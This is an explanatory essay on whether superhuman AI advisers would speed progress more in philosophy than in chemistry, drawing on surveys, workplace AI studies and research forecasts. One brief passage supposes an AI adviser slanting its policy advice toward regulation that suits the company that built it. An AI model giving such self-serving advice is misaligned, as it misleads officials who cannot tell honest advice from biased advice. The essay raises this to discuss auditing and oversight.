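# Would superhuman AI advisers speed progress more in philosophy than in chemistry?

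## The question and what "more progress" means

A superhuman AI adviser is an AI system that gives better answers and advice than the best human experts in a field, cheaply and to many people at once. Discussions of their uses tend to start with medicine, engineering and the natural sciences, where researchers already settle questions at a steady rate. Other fields have a poorer record, including philosophy, where people still argue about free will and the basis of morality as they did two thousand years ago. It is unclear whether better advisers would help philosophers more or less than they would help chemists.

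Rob Wiblin put this question to the researcher Carl Shulman in July 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Wiblin remarked that people generally think they understand chemistry better than philosophy. He asked whether superhuman advisers might therefore bring more progress in philosophy than in chemistry, because chemists are already doing all right and philosophers are struggling.

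Shulman was sympathetic, but he first distinguished two kinds of progress. Absolute progress is how much new knowledge a field gains in a given time. He said physical scientists are already very good at producing definitive knowledge, and a large addition of AI research capacity would make them better still. Shulman described relative progress loosely, as how drastically different things would look. It can be defined more precisely as how many times faster a field moves than it did before the AI help arrived. He thought the answers to questions of judgement might be revolutionary compared with what people have now, even if they were still not very accurate, chiefly because bias distorts so much present opinion on those questions.

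Shulman's answer is narrower than the question. He says that it "could be" so, and he is mostly thinking of controversial factual disputes in politics, with philosophy as one part of a larger group. He does not claim that philosophers would overtake chemists in the amount of new knowledge they produce.

### The assumed adviser

The question takes for granted an adviser that is capable, cheap and honest, and each of these assumptions matters.

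A capable adviser means one that is better than the best human experts but can't know what no one could find out. When the evidence leaves a question open, the best possible answer is a probability, and the adviser's advantage is in getting that probability right.

The low price changes which questions people bother to ask. Wiblin gives the example of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Wiblin guesses that Tetlock has always wanted to score thousands of old predictions by newspaper and television pundits. The work has been too laborious. Cheap AI labour makes it routine, and Shulman imagines a watchdog organisation that checks a billion claims.

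Honesty is the hardest of the three to ensure. If an official asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and it recommends a rule that suits OpenAI, the advice could be sound, but the official can't tell. Shulman regards this as a serious problem in its own right, and thinks solving it will require both technical work on inspecting AI systems and auditors whom rival political factions trust. In his question, Wiblin assumes that the advice is honest.

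Wiblin's question also assumes that the advisers are superhuman in both philosophy and chemistry. Someone could agree that such advisers would transform philosophy and still doubt that AI developers will ever build the philosophical one. Wiblin raises this doubt later in the interview, when he says it is harder to see where the training feedback would come from for questions such as "What is time?" So "would AI help philosophy more?" can mean "if we had equally good advisers in both fields" or "given the advisers that developers are likely to produce", and the answer may depend on which is meant.

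### Why chemistry and philosophy

Chemistry represents the fields in which disputes get settled. Chemists can bias or misread an experiment, but they eventually find out whether a process works. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the hard sciences, including chemistry, as the benchmark for his own subject. He argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have on theirs. Philosophy's big questions, as he defines them, are those about mind and body, our knowledge of the external world, the principles of morality, God and free will.

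Chalmers's most concrete comparison is with mathematics. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Chalmers says that none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement, and that almost none has come close. The evidence for chemistry is thinner, because nobody has run what he calls a "ChemPapers Survey", which would regularly ask chemists what they take the big questions to be and how they answer them. He predicts that such a survey would show far more convergence than philosophy has had, which is very plausible but untested.

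*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey of 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of the 7,685 approached in 2020. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and on many questions they could endorse more than one.

- In normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong, 37.0% favoured virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32.1% deontology (which starts from duties) and 30.6% consequentialism (which judges actions by their outcomes).
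- On the mind, 51.9% favoured physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and 32.1% rejected it.
- On the external world, 79.5% held that it is real and that we can know about it. This was among the widest agreements on the main questions.

Philosophers' opinions also change slowly. Bourget and Chalmers had run an earlier survey in 2009, and among people who answered both, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points in eleven years. The sample over-represents men and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the theory of knowledge), and the questions lean towards the analytic tradition of English-speaking departments. But when Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialism and gender, few figures shifted by more than three points, so the three-way split in ethics is not due to who responded.

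Much of what people want advice about lies between the two examples. Shulman's list of fields that lack a solid consensus includes social science, forecasting, history and foreign affairs as well as philosophy. Forecasting is the closest of these to chemistry, since events eventually settle most forecasts. But the world has only one economic history, so someone learning to predict recessions has few to learn from. Social scientists have plenty of data and still disagree. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Would Disagreement Undermine Progress?*, cite a claim by the philosopher Herman Cappelen that economists agree no more about their big questions than philosophers do about theirs. Policy questions often mix facts with values. Which committee will hold up a vaccine's approval is a factual question, but how much risk a volunteer in a vaccine trial may take is partly an ethical one, and there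 the adviser again faces the 37%, 32% and 31% split.

### Three yardsticks

To see how the measures differ, suppose chemists produce 100 results a year without AI advisers and 300 with them, while philosophers go from 2 to 20.

| | Chemistry | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Results a year without advisers | 100 | 2 |
| Results a year with advisers | 300 | 20 |
| Absolute gain | 200 more | 18 more |
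| Relative gain | 3 times | 10 times |
| Value of the gain, if one philosophical result is worth 15 chemical ones | 200 | 270 |

Chemistry gains far more in absolute terms, with 200 extra results a year against 18 for philosophy, but philosophy gains more in relative terms, since its pace has risen tenfold and that of chemistry threefold. Philosophers would do what used to be a century's worth of work in ten years, while chemists would need about 33. Both descriptions are correct, so two people using different measures could argue about which field sped up more while agreeing on all the facts.

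The relative yardstick is biased towards philosophy because it exaggerates progress in any field that starts from almost nothing. If the advisers had raised philosophy from 2 results to 8, its pace would have quadrupled and it would still have "beaten" chemistry, with only six extra results.

A third yardstick weighs results by their value. If one philosophical result is worth 15 chemical ones, the 18 extra results in philosophy are worth 270 chemical results, more than the 200 extra results in chemistry. Philosophy gains more value than chemistry if each philosophical result is worth more than 200 divided by 18, or a little over 11, chemical ones. Anyone deciding where to use scarce AI effort should care most about this yardstick, together with the effort each result takes, because neither a raw count nor a multiple measures the value of the extra knowledge.

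Shulman hints at something like it. He says that questions data alone will never pin down account for "an enormous amount of import for human life". But he is describing the whole class of such questions, including policy disputes, and he gives no exchange rate for philosophy by itself. Such a rate would be hard to give, because how much a settled question in ethics is worth compared with a new catalyst or drug is itself partly an ethical question, and the survey shows how philosophers divide on those. A consequentialist might value a result by the good that people will do with it. Someone who values understanding for its own sake would use another scale, and their answers could fall on opposite sides of 11.

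### Why philosophical results are hard to count

The example also simplifies by assuming that philosophical results can be counted at all. Counting is not simple even in chemistry, where a minor new compound and a new class of reaction would each be one entry, and it is much harder in philosophy.

Chalmers offers the most workable measure of progress, which is convergence, or the rise in agreement on an answer between the start and end of a period. To measure agreement, he suggests an adapted form of a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>. D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement between pairs of survey respondents, and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. If 20% of pairs disagree when chance would produce 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

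Agreement is not enough, however, since a whole profession can agree on a mistake. Chalmers therefore requires convergence to the truth, but applying that measure means already knowing the answer. For example, philosophers appear to have moved towards atheism over the past two centuries, and atheists and theists will disagree about whether that is progress. Chemists face the same difficulty in principle, but they can cite working products as evidence.

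Measuring progress by convergence on big questions also leaves out much of what philosophers achieve, as Chalmers admits. Philosophers rule views out, work out what follows from what, and come to understand better why someone would hold a position or give it up. His standard example of a settled negative result is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, because a person can have good reason to believe something true and still be right only by luck. Yet in the 2020 survey, 23.6% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the justified-true-belief analysis, so it is unclear whether a count of progress should include this result fully, partly or not at all.

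Disagreement can grow even as a field makes progress. Dellsén and colleagues describe a community of experts who all accept the same answer until half of them move to a different one that is closer to the truth. The experts' views are now closer to the truth on average, but a measure based on agreement would show a loss because agreement has fallen. Dellsén and colleagues conclude that disagreement need not stop progress but often stops people from telling which developments are progress and how much progress they represent. They also list four leading accounts of what scientific progress consists in: getting closer to the truth, solving problems, accumulating knowledge, and making better understanding possible. Each would give a different tally for the same year's work.

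Researchers have also tended to stop calling a question philosophical once they had reliable methods for answering it. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy. If AI advisers helped to explain consciousness through brain experiments, the result might well be counted as progress in neuroscience rather than philosophy.

Results in philosophy also vary in size. The Aristotelian Society's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) observes that philosophers have broken the classic big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones. If only a big question with a near-universal answer counts as a result, philosophy's yearly figure is close to zero, and a single success would produce an enormous multiple. Philosophers already produce a great many results if every small technical finding counts, and advisers could multiply these without bringing anyone nearer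 to knowing whether people have free will. The tenfold gain in the example therefore depends on which kind of result the "2" counts.

Despite these problems, it still makes sense to talk about progress in philosophy, and most philosophers believe there has been some. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 46.6% said there has been a little, 41.7% a lot, and only 3.8% none. But the problems are a reason to doubt any precise multiple for progress in philosophy. A claim about large gains is safer when it names a particular question and says what better answers to it would look like.

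People who agree on all this can still differ over which fields would gain most, because they differ over what holds a field back. On the view closest to Shulman's, the largest gains go to fields where people now reason badly, since these have the most headroom, the gap between how well people answer a field's questions now and how well they could. Others expect the largest gains in fields that need no experiments. On this ground, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophy could move faster than subjects that have to wait for physical processes, because people do philosophy mostly by thinking. Still others expect the largest gains in fields where someone can check the answers, because checking gives developers a signal to train on. By that reasoning, chemistry should gain more than philosophy, whose answers Bentham's Bulldog concedes are "generally unverifiable".

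## The case for larger gains where people reason badly

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that the largest gains will come where people reason badly. His argument starts from the claim that bias in the hard sciences does not last. Chemists and physicists can try many analyses and publish the one that comes out well (p-hacking), fake experiments, or steer money towards weak projects. But data accumulate and improve, and eventually someone builds something on the result, so a catalyst that doesn't speed up its reaction is hard to defend for long.

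On other questions, Shulman says, people could have all the data and still have room to disagree. Examples might be whether a foreign government is bluffing, or how many jobs a past reform created. The most reasonable answer is then a probability, and no later event forces people who got it wrong to admit it. If a claim deserves a probability of 70%, people will treat it as certain when it suits them and as false when it doesn't. Shulman blames a double standard, in which people ask whether they *can* believe what suits them and whether they *must* believe what doesn't. An adviser without this bias would say 70%, and people could act on that estimate.

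Shulman's last premise is that such questions, taken together, matter a great deal to human life. His longest example is pandemic policy. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks that spending $100 billion a year to prevent such a pandemic would have been worthwhile. That is right if the yearly chance was around 1% and the spending would have prevented it, since 1% of $10 trillion is $100 billion. Nobody can prove that the chance was 1% rather than 0.3% or 3%, but a government that wrongly treats it as zero will spend almost nothing on prevention, which can cost trillions.

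If this argument is right, honest advice would change people's answers most on questions that data never settle. The most secure premise is that the hard sciences correct their errors, although they do so more slowly for results that nobody builds on. The claim that an unbiased adviser would greatly improve answers to questions that data don't settle needs more support, because bias is only one reason people disagree.

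### Why bias survives weak evidence

Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, shows how data can correct bias in one field and leave it unchanged in another. A person multiplies the odds they first gave a claim by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a sceptic first gives a claim a 1% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 99) and an enthusiast gives it 99% (odds of 99 to 1).

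| Starting view | After evidence of a million to one | After evidence of two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 1% | 99.99% | 2% |
| Enthusiast, 99% | more than 99.99% | 99.5% |

If one person starts out 99% confident in a claim and another 1% confident, how close they end up depends on the strength of the evidence, even when both update by Bayes' rule. Evidence that is a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false leaves them about a hundredth of a percentage point apart. If the evidence is only twice as likely, they are still more than 97 points apart.

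Chemists can often build strong evidence by repeating experiments. If 20 independent results each favor a hypothesis by two to one, together they favor it by slightly more than a million to one. Historians can't rerun a war to get more evidence, and 20 philosophical arguments for a view support it little more than one would if they all rely on the same intuition.

Bias also affects how people weigh evidence. Shulman says that an assessment may involve a hundred small decisions, and that bias in each can put the answer "radically off". Suppose 20 independent pieces of evidence bear on a claim, 12 for it and 8 against, and each shifts the odds by a factor of two. Someone who starts at 50% and counts them all has a net four pieces in favour, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. An opponent who dismisses half of the favourable pieces counts 6 against 8 and ends at 20%. A supporter who dismisses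 half of the unfavourable ones ends at 99.6%. Neither has lied, and each dismissal may have seemed reasonable at the time.

An unbiased adviser would count all 20. It is less clear what probability it should start from. To forecast a recession, it can start from how often recessions have happened. No such frequency exists for whether moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, and two people can start far apart on that question without wanting either answer to be true. Given evidence that is twice as likely if moral facts are independent as if they aren't, an honest adviser that starts at 1% will move to 2%, and an equally honest one that starts at 99% will move to 99.5%. Removing wishful thinking therefore leads advisers to the same answer only if the evidence is strong or something else fixes the starting point. This is the weakest part of Shulman's argument, and it is weaker for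 philosophy than for policy.

### What an unbiased estimate is worth

Forecasters often measure the accuracy of a probability with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim turns out true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. For a claim whose true probability is 70%, a person who says 70% scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the claim is true and 0.7², or 0.49, if it is false. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. A person who says 100% can expect 0.30, and one who says 0% can expect 0.70.

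In general, if the true probability is q and someone states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The q(1 − q) term is uncertainty that no adviser can remove. The (p − q)² term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and an unbiased adviser removes it. For the 70% claim, the penalty is 0.09 for people who say 100% and 0.49 for people who say 0%. Someone who says 50% has an expected score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.30 of a partisan who says 100%, even though the partisan leaned the right way.

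Expected scores illustrate Shulman's contrast between fields. If half the public assigns a claim a probability of 100% and the other half assigns it 0%, their average expected score is 0.50. Adopting the adviser's 70% lowers the score to 0.21, an improvement of 0.29. On a settled question where everyone says 99% and the true figure is 99.9%, perfect advice improves the score by less than 0.0001.

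The same arithmetic favours philosophy less than it first appears to. With the public still evenly divided between certainty and denial, the gain is 0.49 if the true probability is 99% and 0.25 if it is 50%. So an unbiased estimate helps most where the evidence already points firmly one way and half the public rejects it, and least where the honest answer is close to even. If an honest adviser spread its confidence over virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism about as evenly as philosophers now divide among them, it would mainly make each camp less sure of its view. That would improve accuracy, but few people would say it had settled anything in ethics.

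### The headroom argument

Wiblin's own suggestion, that advisers might help most where people are floundering, doesn't depend on bias. Suppose researchers in one field already answer 95% of a fixed list of questions correctly, while researchers in another answer 55% of their list correctly. Perfect advice can add only 5 percentage points in the first field but 45 in the second. The errors could come from bias, ignorance, lack of time or sheer difficulty, as long as advice can remove the cause.

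But some errors may be impossible for any adviser to correct, so the best attainable answers may be right well under 100% of the time. Shulman has some evidence of headroom on disputed questions. Some people forecast particular events better than others, so the rest could improve at least that much. There are no comparable accuracy scores for philosophers. If the best attainable answers to the second list were right only 60% of the time, its headroom would be 5 points, the same as for the first.

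The 5 points for the advanced field are just as doubtful, because real fields don't have a fixed list of questions. Suppose chemists answer 950 questions out of 1,000 correctly, and those answers raise another 1,000, of which they can so far answer 100. They now answer 1,050 out of 2,000, or 52.5%. Their headroom has grown from 5 points to as much as 47.5, although they have not become worse at chemistry. The old results may also be less reliable than the 95% figure suggests, since Shulman says only about half of the studies in prestigious scientific journals may replicate.

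Headroom is therefore a reason to expect larger gains in philosophy on the questions people already ask, if better answers are attainable. It doesn't suggest that chemists are running out of things to learn, and new discoveries are most of what people mean by progress in chemistry.

### Noah Smith's case for the middle

In *A conversation with Claude*, an exchange with a chatbot published on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith bets that AI science will run into some of the same limits as human science. He expects that where data are sparse, both people and AI will struggle to produce more than conjectures and ideas for gathering more data. He also expects that AI can't go much further where people have already found most of what there is to know, as he thinks they have in fundamental physics. These two limits favour fields with plenty of data and plenty left to discover.

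Chemistry seems to be one of these. Smith suspects that subjects such as materials science and biology may contain useful patterns too complex for a person to hold in mind, and that AI will be able to find and use them. Philosophy looks more like a field with sparse data. There are many arguments about free will, but few observations that would differ depending on who is right.

Near the end of the exchange, however, Smith guesses that AI might "solve" social science while only doubling the power of natural science, though he admits that this is hand-waving. He adds that the largest gains in human welfare might come from understanding our own biology, emotions and society. His view is close to what Shulman says about policy disputes, but it gives less support to the case for large gains in philosophy, because social scientists have a great deal of data about a very complicated subject and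 philosophers mostly don't.

Another difference is that Smith is asking where AI will discover things, while Shulman is asking where it will improve what people believe, which can happen without any discovery. Someone who lowers their confidence from 100% to 70% on a question with sparse data has a more accurate opinion, and may make better decisions, without having learned any new fact about the world. Sparse data is therefore a strong objection to expecting philosophical discoveries, but a weaker one to expecting better-calibrated philosophical opinions.

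### Whether weaker performers gain more from AI

Economists have tested a related idea, that AI helps the worst-performing workers most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant that suggested replies during chats. It was built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Agents got access at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had the assistant with those who hadn't received it yet or never did.

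With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in the number they resolved per hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

The explanation probably lies in the assistant's training. The developers used past chats and gave extra weight to those of the top performers, so weaker agents were in effect getting tips from their best colleagues, while the best agents were being shown what they already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the two groups began to write more alike, with the similarity of their messages rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

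The assistant's effect on different topics gives some support to Smith's view. It shortened chats by about 10% on the two most common topics, by 14% on moderately rare ones and by 11% on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle the routine problems, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest to learn from. The differences are small, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues sensibly conclude that, in general, gains may be greatest where the AI's ability most exceeds the workers', which needn't be where the AI performs best.

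GPT-3 is now several generations old, and more recent experiments have had more mixed results. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a four-week randomised trial in January and February 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, covering 5,940 support agents with less than a year in the job. About half of them got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings, on a scale from one to five. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.812 points in the lowest-rated fifth, by 0.185 in the next and by 0.076 in the middle one. It made no significant difference in the fourth, and it lowered ratings in the highest-rated fifth by 0.283.

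The best agents did clearly worse with the assistant, although they used it in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest. Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted their routines. These agents handled several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer in other conversations before returning to the customer. Advice that helps a novice can distract an expert, but this result is weak evidence about an adviser that is better than every expert.

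Another result from Alibaba is more worrying for philosophy. Across all agents, customers gave higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules still limited what agents could offer, so agents could explain things faster and better without being able to fix more problems. Only the return visits showed that better ratings didn't mean more problems were fixed. Philosophers have no comparable check, so they could easily mistake more satisfying answers for more accurate ones.

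Results differ in studies where the advice is less reliable or harder to judge. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), the AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants on tasks within its ability. On a task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

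In an experiment, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs open-ended business advice from an AI. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) reports that weaker performers did worse with the AI and stronger ones did better. A review, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), reports that revenue rose 15% for the most able quarter.

*Verified, not generated* suggests that the split arises because AI narrows gaps when it carries expertise that weaker users lack, or when its output is reliably good, but widens gaps or does harm when users must decide which advice to accept. This fits most of the results, but the support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had to decide, and they took up only 38% of the suggestions on average. Perhaps the speed of feedback matters too. A support agent sees the customer's reply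 within minutes, while an entrepreneur may wait months to find out whether a new price was a mistake.

Two other experiments from 2026 suggest that both patterns still occur with newer systems. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that AI access substantially narrowed the gap between less and more educated participants. People who relied heavily on the AI did well even if they engaged little with the task. On a follow-up, however, they did substantially better only if they had also engaged closely with the original task.

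Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised performance on average. Skill at questioning the model and at filtering and checking its output predicted who benefited, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little, and some did worse than they would have without the model.

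### From workers to whole fields

The larger gains for novices than for experienced agents may not carry over to philosophy and chemistry, because the novices in these studies were mostly catching up with people who already did the job better. When a whole field reasons badly, there may be no one in it whose habits are worth copying, and no agreed way to identify such a person if there is one. The software company could identify its best agents from resolved chats and customer ratings, but philosophers have no way to rank one another by the share of their views that turned out to be true.

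A worker's low score is also easier to interpret than a field's slow progress. Two agents at the same company deal with similar customers, so if one resolves twice as many problems, the difference is probably skill. Philosophers and chemists work on different questions, so slow progress in philosophy could mean that philosophers reason badly or that they reason well about very hard questions. The comparison with the novice holds only if they reason badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other occupations and AI systems, and extending them to fields of knowledge is an even bigger step.

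A superhuman adviser would not need to copy human experts, so the lack of expert philosophers would not by itself stop it from helping. But if it doesn't rely on copying experts, the support-agent studies are not evidence for what it would do.

The findings about judgement probably carry over better. If people need good judgement to benefit from advice, people who reason badly about a subject may also choose badly among the answers an adviser offers. A partisan can ask for the best arguments on each side and remember only one side's. Shulman's adviser would limit this by giving a single honest probability, but the partisan would still have to accept it. Where users have to sort good advice from bad, fields that already have high standards of argument may gain more, contrary to the headroom argument.

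### Political disputes and pure philosophy

Shulman's argument therefore seems stronger for politicised factual disputes than for pure philosophy. On a question such as whether a vaccine is safe, large groups of people want a particular answer, and the evidence is often strong enough to settle it. Few people have a stake in whether time really passes or whether numbers exist, but philosophers still disagree about these questions, which suggests that their disagreement has some cause other than political bias.

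Bias also affects philosophy. A philosopher who has defended a theory for thirty years has a reputation to protect. Many people would rather not hear that they ought to give away most of their income or stop eating meat, and others have religious reasons to favour one account of morality. Shulman's argument applies more naturally to these questions than to the nature of time, but the size of the gain still depends on how much of the disagreement comes from bias, which nobody has measured.

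Wiblin asked Shulman for a philosophical or moral controversy that AI might resolve. Shulman avoided naming a current one, because any example would offend some of the audience, and turned to history. He said that moral disputes often involve false claims about how the world works. Supporters of the divine right of kings held that God had given monarchs a mandate to rule. Opponents of admitting women to the professions argued that it would be bad because women did not want to enter. Shulman points out that if that were true, a ban would have been pointless. These opponents also predicted that reform would cause social harms, which he counts as another false claim.

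The debate over admitting women to the professions supports him well. Much of the opposition rested on testable predictions and on arguments that a careful reader could see were incoherent. An honest adviser could have exposed the flaws in both, and people who opposed reform because they believed the predictions would no longer have had a reason to oppose it. Those who thought women should be excluded whatever the consequences would not have changed their minds, but their position would have been much harder to defend in public.

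Divine right is a more awkward example, because no experiment could test whether God had given a king his mandate. Shulman turns instead to philosophical argument, noting that some of the case against basing ethics on divine commands goes back to Plato. He blames scholars paid by monarchs for producing apologetics instead of applying such reasoning consistently. If he is right, good arguments were available for some two thousand years, but too few people were willing and free to use them. That fits his diagnosis of bias well, and it suggests that an adviser's honesty could matter more than any new philosophical discovery it made.

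Both examples are disputes whose outcome most people now accept, so it is easy to see which claims were false. It is harder to tell how much of a live moral dispute is factual. Better evidence about what chickens feel, for instance, might change many minds about animal farming, but it would not show how much a chicken's suffering counts against a person's pleasure in eating it. The disagreement between consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists depends even less on facts, since they could agree on every prediction about what an action will lead to and still disagree about whether it is right. Shulman also proposes to train AIs on rules of reasoning that have worked on checkable questions and apply those rules to philosophy. This depends on good reasoning carrying over to philosophy, which correcting bias is not enough to establish.

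## The case for larger gains where no experiments are needed

In a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation, Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophy is likely to progress quickly because it is "a mostly a priori domain", meaning that philosophers reach their answers mainly by reasoning rather than by observing the world. Once developers can run huge numbers of capable AIs, thinking will be plentiful, and anything that requires contact with the physical world will be scarce. Chemists will still have to wait for their reactions to finish, a delay that philosophers mostly don't face.

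The post's example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take just a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is almost always right has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, and nothing if she expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box nearly always end up richer. But the $1 million is already in the box or it isn't, so taking both gets you $1,000 more either way. No physical experiment would help decide which choice is right, because people who disagree about it already agree on all the physical facts.

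Bentham's Bulldog takes this to show only that AIs could make progress in philosophy quickly if they can make it at all, and puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

### Thinking time and waiting time

How much a field gains from faster thinking depends on how much of its time goes on thinking. If p is the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, then

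speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The (1 − p) term is the time that AI can't shorten, and p/s is the thinking time left after AI speeds it up. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

Suppose, for illustration, that chemists spend 40% of a project's time thinking and philosophers spend 95%. If AI makes thinking 100 times faster, a ten-year chemistry project still needs its six years in the laboratory, but its four years of thinking shrink to about two weeks, so the project runs about 1.7 times faster. A ten-year philosophy project has nine and a half years of thinking, which shrink to about five weeks, and six months of other things, such as waiting for referees. It now takes about seven months in all, so it runs about 17 times faster.

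| How much faster thinking becomes | Speed-up in chemistry (40% thinking) | Speed-up in philosophy (95% thinking) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 1.7 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 times | 1.7 | 19.6 |

After the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, further increases do almost nothing for chemistry, because the six laboratory years don't shrink. The speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p) however fast thinking becomes, and that limit is about 1.7 for chemistry and 20 for philosophy.

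The speedup for philosophy depends heavily on the made-up share of time spent thinking. With thinking 100 times faster, the speedup falls to about 9 times if philosophers spend 90% of their time thinking and rises to about 50 times if they spend 99%. The formula therefore supports a large gap between the fields, but not a specific size for it. The share must also vary within philosophy, because a philosopher of mind whose theory depends on a brain experiment has to wait for the result as long as the neuroscientists do.

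These speed-ups are relative gains. In the earlier example, chemists produced 100 results a year and philosophers produced 2. The new multiples would raise those totals to about 166 and 34, so chemistry would still gain more results a year, about 66 compared with 32.

### How the physical world limits different fields

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also published by Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise expect AI to speed up research most in fields that people can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Neither list includes philosophy or chemistry. Philosophy's methods fit the first list, and chemistry could go on both, since chemists do a great deal of both simulation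 and laboratory work.

Despite the physical limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue partly that fast fields can make up for slow ones, so their forecast could come true even if particle physics and medicine made no progress. The forecast is therefore weak evidence about chemistry in particular.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort as C<sup>0.7</sup> × P<sup>0.3</sup>, where C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical labour and equipment. They take the 0.7 from American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. They also allow for researchers duplicating one another's work. If P stays fixed, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times if research needed no physical inputs.

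The speed-up formula predicts much smaller gains. With p = 0.7, it allows a speed-up of at most 3.3, however much thinking AI supplies. This is because the formula treats laboratory time as fixed, while in the model from MacAskill and Moorhouse, extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments, although the amount needed keeps growing. Chemistry is probably somewhere in between, because a chemist who thinks harder can skip some experiments but not all.

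Another footnote in the same paper covers the limits set by experiments that have to run one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If AIs quickly finish all the work they can do in parallel, adding more AIs will help little. In one version of this model, ten million times as much research effort raises technology's growth rate only about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their forecast then looks less secure, especially as the easiest discoveries run out.

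Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is also optimistic about fields that need experiments. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes several limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the outside world, shortages of data, and systems too chaotic to predict. Biologists, for example, often wait days or weeks for cells to grow or chemical reactions to finish. Amodei still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He is very sceptical about fitting 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

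Amodei expects larger gains than the speed-up formula gives because he thinks a lack of ideas often holds biology back. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If chemistry is similar, a 40% share for thinking understates the gains from better thinking, since some of the six laboratory years are spent on experiments that a better chemist wouldn't have run. Amodei has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI, and he acknowledges that his tenfold figure is a guess.

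Amodei is less confident about economic development, where human constraints matter more, and he doesn't discuss philosophy as a field of research. But his remarks on particle physics suggest a serious problem for the no-experiments argument. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Philosophers are similarly short of data, and nobody knows what they could build to get more.

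Mathematicians don't need experiments because a proof can settle the question. Some philosophical disputes may lack experiments because none would settle them, and reasoning may not settle them either. Despite this difference, the speed-up formula gives both fields the same high value of p.

### Faster and fewer experiments

Chemists may also be able to spend less time in the laboratory, for example by using simulation. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program whose creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters working at their current rate would have needed 80 years to match what AlphaFold did in one year, though they add that experiments still reveal details it misses. AlphaFold was also trained on structures that experimenters had already worked out, so it isn't clear that simulation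 could replace experiments as effectively in areas where chemists have few measurements.

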